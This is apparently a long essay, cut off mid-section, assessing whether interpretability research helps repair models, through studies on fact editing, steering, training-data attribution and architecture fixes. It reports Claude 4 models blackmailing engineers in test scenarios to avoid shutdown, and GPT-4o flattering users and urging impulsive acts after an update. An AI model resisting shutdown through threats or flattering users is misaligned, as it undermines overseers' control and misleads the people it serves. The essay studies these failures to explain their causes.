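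Leo Gao, who has worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives little information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

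His other main argument, about future models, is that if developers don't know why a fix works, they can't tell when it will stop working. The steering of the web agent is a small example, since its success with one prompt format gave no indication that it would do worse with another.

Nanda's team doubts that the next researcher to join the field would achieve most by doing ambitious work, though it does not want such work to stop. The team points to obstacles such as self-repair, the persistent errors of SAEs and the complexity of agents that act over many steps. A reply to Gao raised the more basic objection that a large model contains too much detail for any person to understand, and that without understanding all of it, nobody can rule out hidden structure that would invalidate an explanation.

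In response to the worry about self-deception, Gao points out that ambitious work can be measured too. Researchers can replace a feature with their written explanation of it, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, but it also means that the debugger he describes does not yet exist for the models people use.

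## Does locating a fault make it possible to repair the trained model?

Zhang and colleagues propose improving language models by locating the components behind a behaviour and then steering them. This assumes that the place where a researcher finds a behaviour is also a good place to change it. Researchers have tested this assumption most closely on individual facts.

### Finding and editing a fact

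Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject, while keeping the prompt the same.

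Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

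"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested this idea by rewriting facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps a "key" k, which represents a subject, to a "value" Wk, which represents what the model recalls about that subject.

1. The researchers run the subject's name through the model after various random openings, and average the activations that reach W at the name's last token. This gives the key k\*.
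2. They search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. They replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction as it does for k\*, by a fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the change for k\*. This fraction is close to zero for most subjects but may be large for a subject whose key resembles k\*.

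Meng and colleagues built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 records of false statements to insert, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

| Method | New answer more probable than the true one | Same test, question reworded | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
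| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one, and limited fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems, but its edits worked in one direction only. Changing what the model recalls about the Space Needle did not change what it recalls about Seattle's landmarks. Edits also had side effects. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

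### Edits in the wrong layer

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place. Meng and colleagues had also compared the two on average, and both tracing effects and successful edits peaked in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods normally change. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result as

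rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

The size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well edits there worked. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

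These figures exaggerate the case a little, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks. The choice of layer generally explained much less of the variation there, and tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. One of those tasks was erasing a fact, where the fact's location ought to matter most.

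Both groups can be right, because tracing measures where a fact travels in an ordinary run, while editing depends on where a change can alter the answer. If layer 17 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" and layer 6 adds nothing to any city's score, tracing correctly points to layer 17. But a researcher who makes layer 6 add 5 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without touching the stored fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens, though they find it puzzling, since later layers normally depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. Another possible explanation is the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. Tracing was still useful for editing, because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

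Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the probes had found the right heads, but when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had scored well on the probes.

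The edit's location therefore mattered when the edit was crude, but hardly at all when training had optimised it. Some researchers now skip the search for a location. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a software package's default layer without causal tracing.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

Most developers need much more complex repairs than changing "Seattle" to "Paris". *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a more useful system. A family doctor corrects a model's mistake, and an AI agent finds the internal components responsible, then steers SAE features to improve the model's answers to similar questions. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested repairs of this general kind in *Interpretability without actionability* and got discouraging results.

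In one study, two models judged whether each of 400 patient cases contained a hazard that needed action. A panel of physicians had identified such hazards in 144 of them. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through named concepts, flagged 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

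The researchers then tried four ways of using the models' internals to correct the misses:

- **Concept edits.** In Steerling-8B, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
- **SAE features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average level in detected cases, or to twice that level.
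- **Activation patching.** Despite the name, they did not copy activations from another run. They subtracted Qwen's average activation for missed hazards from its average for detected ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22.
- **Steering.** They did the same at layer 23, up to a higher strength.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
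| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to a high level seen in detected cases | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: SAE features, hazard-related or random | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
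| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only cases that a physician wrote. Strong steering did best, with a net gain of 15 cases, but it left 76% of the misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect information about the hazards but fails to use it, and that current interpretability methods cannot reliably correct this failure.

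### How large was the gap?

The probe may have identified hazards partly by recognizing who wrote each case. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards and 68 of the 256 harmless cases. The other half were real patient messages. A detector with no medical knowledge that called every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of the hazards and wrongly flag 27% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.27)/2, or about 0.83.

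Basu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two sources, but their overall score limits how low each could be. AUROC is the share of hazard–harmless pairs that a detector ranks correctly, so a score of 0.982 means that the probe misranked about 660 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all these errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the probe's AUROC on those pairs would be about 0.93, so the difference between sources can't account for the whole result. For the real messages, which contain only 12 hazards, the same reasoning allows an AUROC as low as about 0.7.

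The probe may have detected something less than "knowledge". It already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied largely on the words in each case.

The model also failed less often than it first appeared to. Basu and colleagues classified answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", and overlooked answers that said the same thing in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had in fact detected about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. The steering direction came from comparing missed with detected cases, so it may partly have reflected how Qwen phrased its advice.

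The headline gap of 53 percentage points also comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different kinds of score. With the original search, the probe's accuracy was 96% and Qwen's was 70%. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured a similar kind of gap without probes, by comparing newer models' written reasoning on cancer cases with their final decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it.

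### How fair were the tests?

The results for Steerling-8B look much like chance. The model appears to have sampled its answers randomly, so a slight disturbance could have produced quite different text. If every answer had the same 36% chance of flagging a hazard, drawing new answers would "correct" 36% of the misses and "lose" 64% of the detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 31% and lost 62%. Nearly all of the model's concept activations were already close to zero, which may be why choosing relevant concepts instead of random ones made no clear difference.

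The SAE was weak. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 features on only 62,662 token activations from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active for each token, whereas some SAEs for Google's Gemma models activate about 10 out of 131,000. No output changed when they edited the features, even random ones. They suggest that Qwen's later layers compensated for the edits. But passing activations through an imperfect SAE would normally change at least a few answers, so the edits may never have taken effect.

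The steering result is more convincing, since at strength 5 the chosen direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random one lost 6. But the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and they don't report how many false alarms the steered model raised. A direction that only made Qwen more cautious would also have corrected misses.

The study therefore supports the claim that a readable signal doesn't guarantee a repair more strongly than the claim that models hold near-perfect knowledge they cannot use. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which would require no change to the model.

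### Repairs compared with better prompts

The experiments on Qwen also lacked a comparison with writing a better prompt. Orgad and colleagues argue that a repair based on interpretability should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact. They consider targeted fixes promising but "not yet fully practical".

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison on a large scale, using two Gemma 2 models and lists of 500 concepts. In one test, each method had to detect a concept in a text. In the other, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the request (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

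score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that fails completely on any of the three gets zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
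| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Stronger steering didn't help, because every method made the model follow requests less well as its strength increased. The web agent described earlier had a similar problem, since strong steering made nearly all of its valid actions invalid.

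Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. They used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to match features to topics, and kept the features that fitted best. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*. Part of the gain may have come from simpler topics, since prompting also scored higher on them. Prompting remained ahead overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

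Inserting a topic differs from correcting an error, and models are trained extensively to follow prompts. A prompt is a weaker defence when users are trying to get around it. Deleting information from the network might be safer in such cases. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes removing sensitive information by editing selected neurons, but such an edit would still have to outperform ordinary fine-tuning to show that the diagnosis was worth the effort.

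There are a few partial successes. Interpretability research inspired the approach behind LoReFT, which outperformed LoRA in *AxBench*, but LoReFT did not outperform prompting and does not depend on diagnosing a particular fault. A case from robot learning, cited by Orgad and colleagues, comes closer to a repair guided by a diagnosis. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find demonstrations that worsened a robot's performance. They achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. However, the fault they located was in the data, and they fixed it by training on better examples rather than by editing the trained network.

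## Can a diagnosis tell whether data, training or architecture is at fault?

A developer can know the mechanism of a failure in some detail and still not know what to change before the next training run. Take the classifier that labels anything orange as a basketball. Suppose an analyst finds units that respond to orange and raise the "basketball" score directly. At least four different origins could have produced that circuit:

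- **Data.** The training photographs contained no other orange objects.
- **Objective.** There were a few pumpkins, but the objective gave them so little weight that getting them wrong cost almost nothing.
- **Optimisation.** The network learned colour first because it was easier, and training stopped before it learned shape.
- **Architecture.** Each unit could see only a tiny patch of the image, too small to show the outline of a ball.

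Faults in the data, the training and the architecture need different remedies. To tell them apart, the developer has to retrain the network with one factor changed and the rest held fixed, for example by adding pumpkins to the training data or by training for longer. Each version needs several runs, because the mechanism behind the failure can also vary with the random starting weights.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit research neglects how circuits arise and often examines a single model at a single point in training. One of their examples is neurons that respond to only one class of image. Later work found that these neurons, once seen as a promising way to understand image classifiers, harmed performance and were left over from early training.

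Different kinds of training leave different traces inside a network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared 61 models deliberately trained to behave oddly. Even among models with the same behaviour at the same strength, the training objective and the way the data was generated affected how much interpretability methods could reveal. But the objectives that left the clearest traces for one behaviour often did not do so for another, so an analyst can't infer the origin of a behaviour directly from its traces.

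### A transformer that could not learn to multiply

Small networks take little compute to retrain, which makes it possible to study the origins of a failure properly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Their results don't show what current frontier models can do.

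Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. Each digit cₖ of the product then follows from

sₖ = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here sₖ adds up the digit products that belong in position k, and rₖ is the carry to the next position. There is no carry into the units. For 12 × 34, the steps are:

| Position k | Digit products | Sum sₖ | Carry in | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
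|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×4 + 2×3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The digits of 408 come out least significant first, as 8, 0, 4. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits are the hardest. The digit c₃ depends on 10 of the 16 digit pairs, four directly and six through carries.

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 multiplication problems. After normal training, it got fewer than 1% of products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. They then trained the same two-layer design on examples that at first included the working, such as "48 + 360 (408)" for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of working, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got 100% of the test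 problems right.

Since the two networks had the same architecture, the design was capable of multiplying. Bai and colleagues looked for what the successful network had that the other lacked:

- They replaced one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each output digit changed. In the failed network, the middle digits did not respond properly to some of the earlier digits they depend on.
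- They trained linear probes to predict the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network.
- They examined the attention patterns. In the successful network, first-layer heads gathered pairs of digits and stored the result at various positions in the sequence. Second-layer heads then collected the pairs needed for each output digit.

The training records showed that the failed network quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂, but never learned c₃ to c₆. Its error on those four digits stopped falling even though almost all the remaining training signal came from them. Bai and colleagues concluded that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes to the weights do not improve.

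### Three cures for one failure

To test this explanation, they returned to normal training and added a term to the objective:

L = L_answer + λ · average of (zₖ − (sₖ + rₖ₋₁))²

Here zₖ is a linear estimate of the running sum, read from two second-layer heads. For 12 × 34, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. The network now reached 99% accuracy with no written working in its training data. Its architecture was unchanged apart from the added linear readouts.

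The diagnosis succeeded here, since the researchers identified missing information, trained the network to compute it, and removed the failure. But the training target came from the formula for multiplication, so someone could have proposed it without looking inside the network. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to this task. Developers rarely know the correct intermediate values for the tasks that language models fail at.

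Changing the data format can help too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications. It got 1% of products right when the digits were written together. With a space between digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because the network predicts each digit from the token before it. If that token is another digit, the same activations have to represent that digit and predict the next one, whereas a space leaves them free for the prediction. Their activation patching results are consistent with this. When they replaced the activations at the space before the thousands digit with those from a problem with a different carry, the network wrote the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases. However, the spaces may instead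 help by giving the network more positions in which to compute, and the experiments did not separate the two explanations. The version without spaces was also trained only once.

Developers could therefore fix much the same failure by changing the training examples, the objective or the input format. The two groups' networks differed in size, digit order and amount of data, so the faults may not have been identical. Successful retraining shows that changing a factor is enough to remove a failure, but not that this factor alone was at fault. Normal training probably failed because it combined this architecture with this way of writing numbers and gave the network only final answers to learn from.

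### Did the architecture create the problem?

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that a network has to combine distant pieces of information to multiply only because researchers write the numbers in a line and give them to a transformer. In long multiplication as children learn it, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

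Wei's alternative uses binary numbers and a grid in which the cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values outside the first column move one row down and one column left. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, every product in the grid is 1, and the first column changes as follows:

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
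|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is 9 in binary. A network with 321 parameters, which takes each cell and its immediate neighbours as input, learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it solved every test problem, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

Wei's network had much less to learn than Bai and colleagues' transformers. The grid already contained every partial product, so the network only had to add and carry. Each cell also came with a signal for whether its value was odd or even, which is most of what the carry rule requires. Training supplied the correct next step for many intermediate states as well as the final answers, and at test time the network could take as many steps as it needed. Wei changed the representation, the training signal and the architecture together,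 so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the architecture. Wei gave the same grid and the same kind of training to five other networks: three transformers, a sequence model called Mamba, and a network that processed each cell separately. None worked on longer numbers. According to Wei, all five learned the single steps perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them.

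That is evidence that the architecture matters for handling longer numbers, but the comparison has weaknesses. The five networks were trained for 10,000 steps and the local one for 30,000, though the local one had already learned the rule after about 4,000. The report of perfect single steps is also hard to reconcile with two of the designs. The network that processed cells separately could not see neighbouring values, and one of the transformers had no information about position, so neither should have been able to tell which value was about to move into a cell.

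Wei is still right on the broader point that how far information has to travel depends on both the representation and the architecture. If a network fails because the two are badly matched, changing either might fix it, and there may be no answer to which one is at fault.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Nobody can retrain a large language model for every suspected cause. Training-data attribution offers a cheaper way to investigate one kind of origin, by estimating which training examples contributed most to a behaviour. Influence functions, the method behind the robot repair described earlier, ask what would happen if one example had counted slightly more during training. As Barez and colleagues set it out, the influence of a training example z is

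I(z) = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the trained weights, L(z, θ) is the model's error on the example z, and M(θ) is the quantity to explain, such as the error on a failed test question. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the training error, which describe how steeply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would increase the test error.

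Consider an invented model that outputs its single weight, θ, as its guess for every case. Its error on a value z is ½(θ − z)². Training on the values 1, 2 and 9 sets θ to their average, 4. Suppose the correct answer for a test case is 2. The gradient of the test error is 4 − 2 = 2, and H is 1. The influence of the 9 is −2 × (4 − 9) = 10, while the influence of the 1 is −2 × (4 − 1) = −6. The formula correctly identifies the 9 as the harmful value but overestimates the effect of deleting it. It predicts that the test error would fall by 10/3, or about 3.3. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives a guess of 1.5 and lowers the error by only about 1.9.

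The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H can be inverted, and neither is usually true of large networks. Barez and colleagues report that the original version performs poorly in practice. Newer versions use an approximation to H that can always be inverted, and researchers have applied them to models with billions of parameters. Another method, TracIn, avoids the inversion. It adds up how far training on an example would have lowered the test error at each of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

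Datamodels are closer to the retraining test. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. Training that many models takes a lot of compute, but a method called TRAK approximates the result with far fewer.

Attribution methods can also measure different things. Some estimate the usual effect of an example if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, which is what a developer needs to know when planning the next model. Others estimate how much an example affected one particular model, given when the model saw it, which is more useful for explaining a failure in that model. Biderman and colleagues note that these estimates can differ because data seen later in training has more influence, and that researchers often confuse the two.

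Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens of training data for the longest passages that also appear word for word in a model's output. This helps find text that the model may have memorised, but a match doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer, and an influential document may not match. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model had to translate an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Influence functions picked out a text about a pop singer's career that alternated between English and Chinese sentences.

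All these methods divide responsibility among the training examples and treat the objective and architecture as fixed. In the multiplication experiments, every training example was correct, and a different objective or format would have solved the problem. An attribution method would still have given some of the examples high scores, and would not have identified either solution.

### Comparing checkpoints

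Checkpoints can also show when a behaviour began, which narrows down its possible causes. If a model starts flattering users only during reinforcement learning, the reward is an obvious candidate. But later training can also bring out something the model learned earlier, as may have happened with OpenAI's toxic persona feature.

An internal change that comes just before a change in a model's behavior did not necessarily cause it. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which Chen and colleagues noticed that a language model developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before its grammar improved. Chen and colleagues then changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Most similar work lacks this test. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have nearly always found early signs of a change by looking back from a finished model,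 rather than by predicting what would happen next.

OpenAI investigated the goblins by using checkpoints to track how often its model mentioned them during training, with and without the "Nerdy" prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which the company took as evidence that the habit had spread beyond the responses that earned the reward. It then removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Because OpenAI made both changes, a decline in later models would not show how much each contributed.

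### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI had more trouble isolating the cause of an earlier failure. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

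In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

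Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which may be why nobody anticipated the problem. Suppose the main reward favours a balanced answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and two new changes each add 2 points for flattery. The balanced answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but loses by 1 with both. A developer who tests the changes separately will find nothing wrong, and one who removes either from the finished update will fix the problem and seem to have found its only cause.

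Restoring the old model showed that the cause lay somewhere in the update, but not which changes were responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the updated model with different changes left out. It reports no such experiment and no analysis of the model's activations. Its explanation, which it called an "early assessment", is plausible but untested.

Interpretability might help catch some cases like this before training. "Persona Vectors" (Chen et al., 2025) describes directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can use them to flag fine-tuning data that is likely to strengthen a trait. The method would probably be less useful if the fault lay in how several rewards combined.

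### Testing rival origins in Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) more directly tested competing explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Other training might have generalised badly. Or safety training might have left a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hardly covered agents that use tools. In that case, Claude might have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from sources such as science fiction.

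The researchers compared a base model trained on general chat transcripts with one first trained on stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although they were not written to address blackmail. The researchers also varied the safety examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused opportunities to misbehave reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included discussion of the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

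Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. The better evidence for this is that alignment improved during later reinforcement learning, even in models without the new data. If that stage had been rewarding misconduct, alignment should have worsened. The effect of the stories is weaker evidence, because good examples could suppress blackmail whatever had caused it.

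Even a developer with full access to the training data may not find a single cause of a failure. Anthropic looked for the source of biased reasoning in its models, going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no definitive cause, although more alignment training reduced the problem.

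## Which architectural changes came from looking inside trained networks?

When the fault lies in the architecture, a developer has to change the design and train a new network. Defenders of interpretability often cite a few cases in which researchers did this after looking inside a trained network. Such a case is convincing only if the observation came before the change, because it is easy to think of a reason for an improvement afterwards.

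### AlexNet's filters

In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photograph, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. An error means that the right label is not among the classifier's top five guesses. AlexNet's first layer slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter covered 11×11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

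In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made pictures of what a convolutional network's filters responded to. They chose one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The pictures revealed two problems. First-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too sparsely. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels seem to repeat every 20 if the network samples only every fourth pixel.

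Zeiler and Fergus therefore cut the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The pictures became cleaner, and the error rate on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

They report that the observation came first. But they didn't test the two changes separately, and their network also had dense connections in three later layers where AlexNet's were sparse. Without any visual diagnosis, they enlarged those three layers and reduced the error further, to 16.0%. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* describes tools for finding similar artefacts in feature maps (the grids of activations that filters produce), so that developers can choose architectures that avoid them.

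### Droplets in StyleGAN

NVIDIA's StyleGAN generates realistic pictures of faces and other subjects. Its generator makes the images, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. Many of the generated images contained blobs that looked like water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) examined the generator's feature maps and found a droplet for almost every image, even when none was visible in the finished picture. This was puzzling, because the discriminator should have learned to detect such a consistent flaw.

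They suspected a normalisation step that rescales each feature map separately:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the map's values and σ is their standard deviation. This step erases differences in strength between maps. If one map alternates between 1 and −1 and another between 3 and −3, both come out as 1 and −1.

A single spike can get around this. Suppose a map has 10,000 values, half of them 1 and half −1, and one of them changes to 300. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.2, so normalisation shrinks all the other values to about 0.3 in size. A generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by changing the size of the spike. Karras and colleagues proposed that the droplet was this spike.

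To test the idea, they removed the normalisation step, and the droplets disappeared completely. In the original generator, droplets didn't form in perhaps 0.1% of images, and those images were severely corrupted, which suggests that the generator depended on the droplet.

Simply deleting the step would have cost users some control over the images. StyleGAN lets them combine styles at different levels of detail, and a style can amplify some feature maps by a factor of ten or more, so something has to compensate. Karras and colleagues replaced the step with one that estimates the amplification from the weights:

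w″_ijk = s_i w_ijk / √(Σ_{i,k} (s_i w_ijk)² + ε)

The style multiplies input map i by s_i. The filter weight w_ijk connects input map i to output map j at position k, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula doesn't use the values in the feature map, so a spike can no longer change the scaling.

The new design removed the droplets and kept the control over style. It hardly changed FID, the usual measure of image quality, which compares generated images with real ones statistically (lower is better). FID went from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 for cars. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributed the droplets to the architecture, for encouraging some activations to grow too large, but proposed a different fix.

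The finished model, StyleGAN2, reached an FID of 2.84 for faces, mostly through other changes. The largest improvement, from 4.34 to 3.31, came from a new architecture that Karras and colleagues chose by training all nine combinations of three generators and three discriminators. The rest came after they measured how much each resolution in the trained network contributed to the final image and found that the highest contributed less than expected. They suspected that its layers were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers, and FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84. But larger networks improved the original StyleGAN by almost as much, from 4.40 to 3.98, so a developer could have found much of this gain just by trying a bigger model.

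### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. For example, if a language model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and each word is one token, an induction head would find the first "Mrs" and copy "Dursley".

1. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
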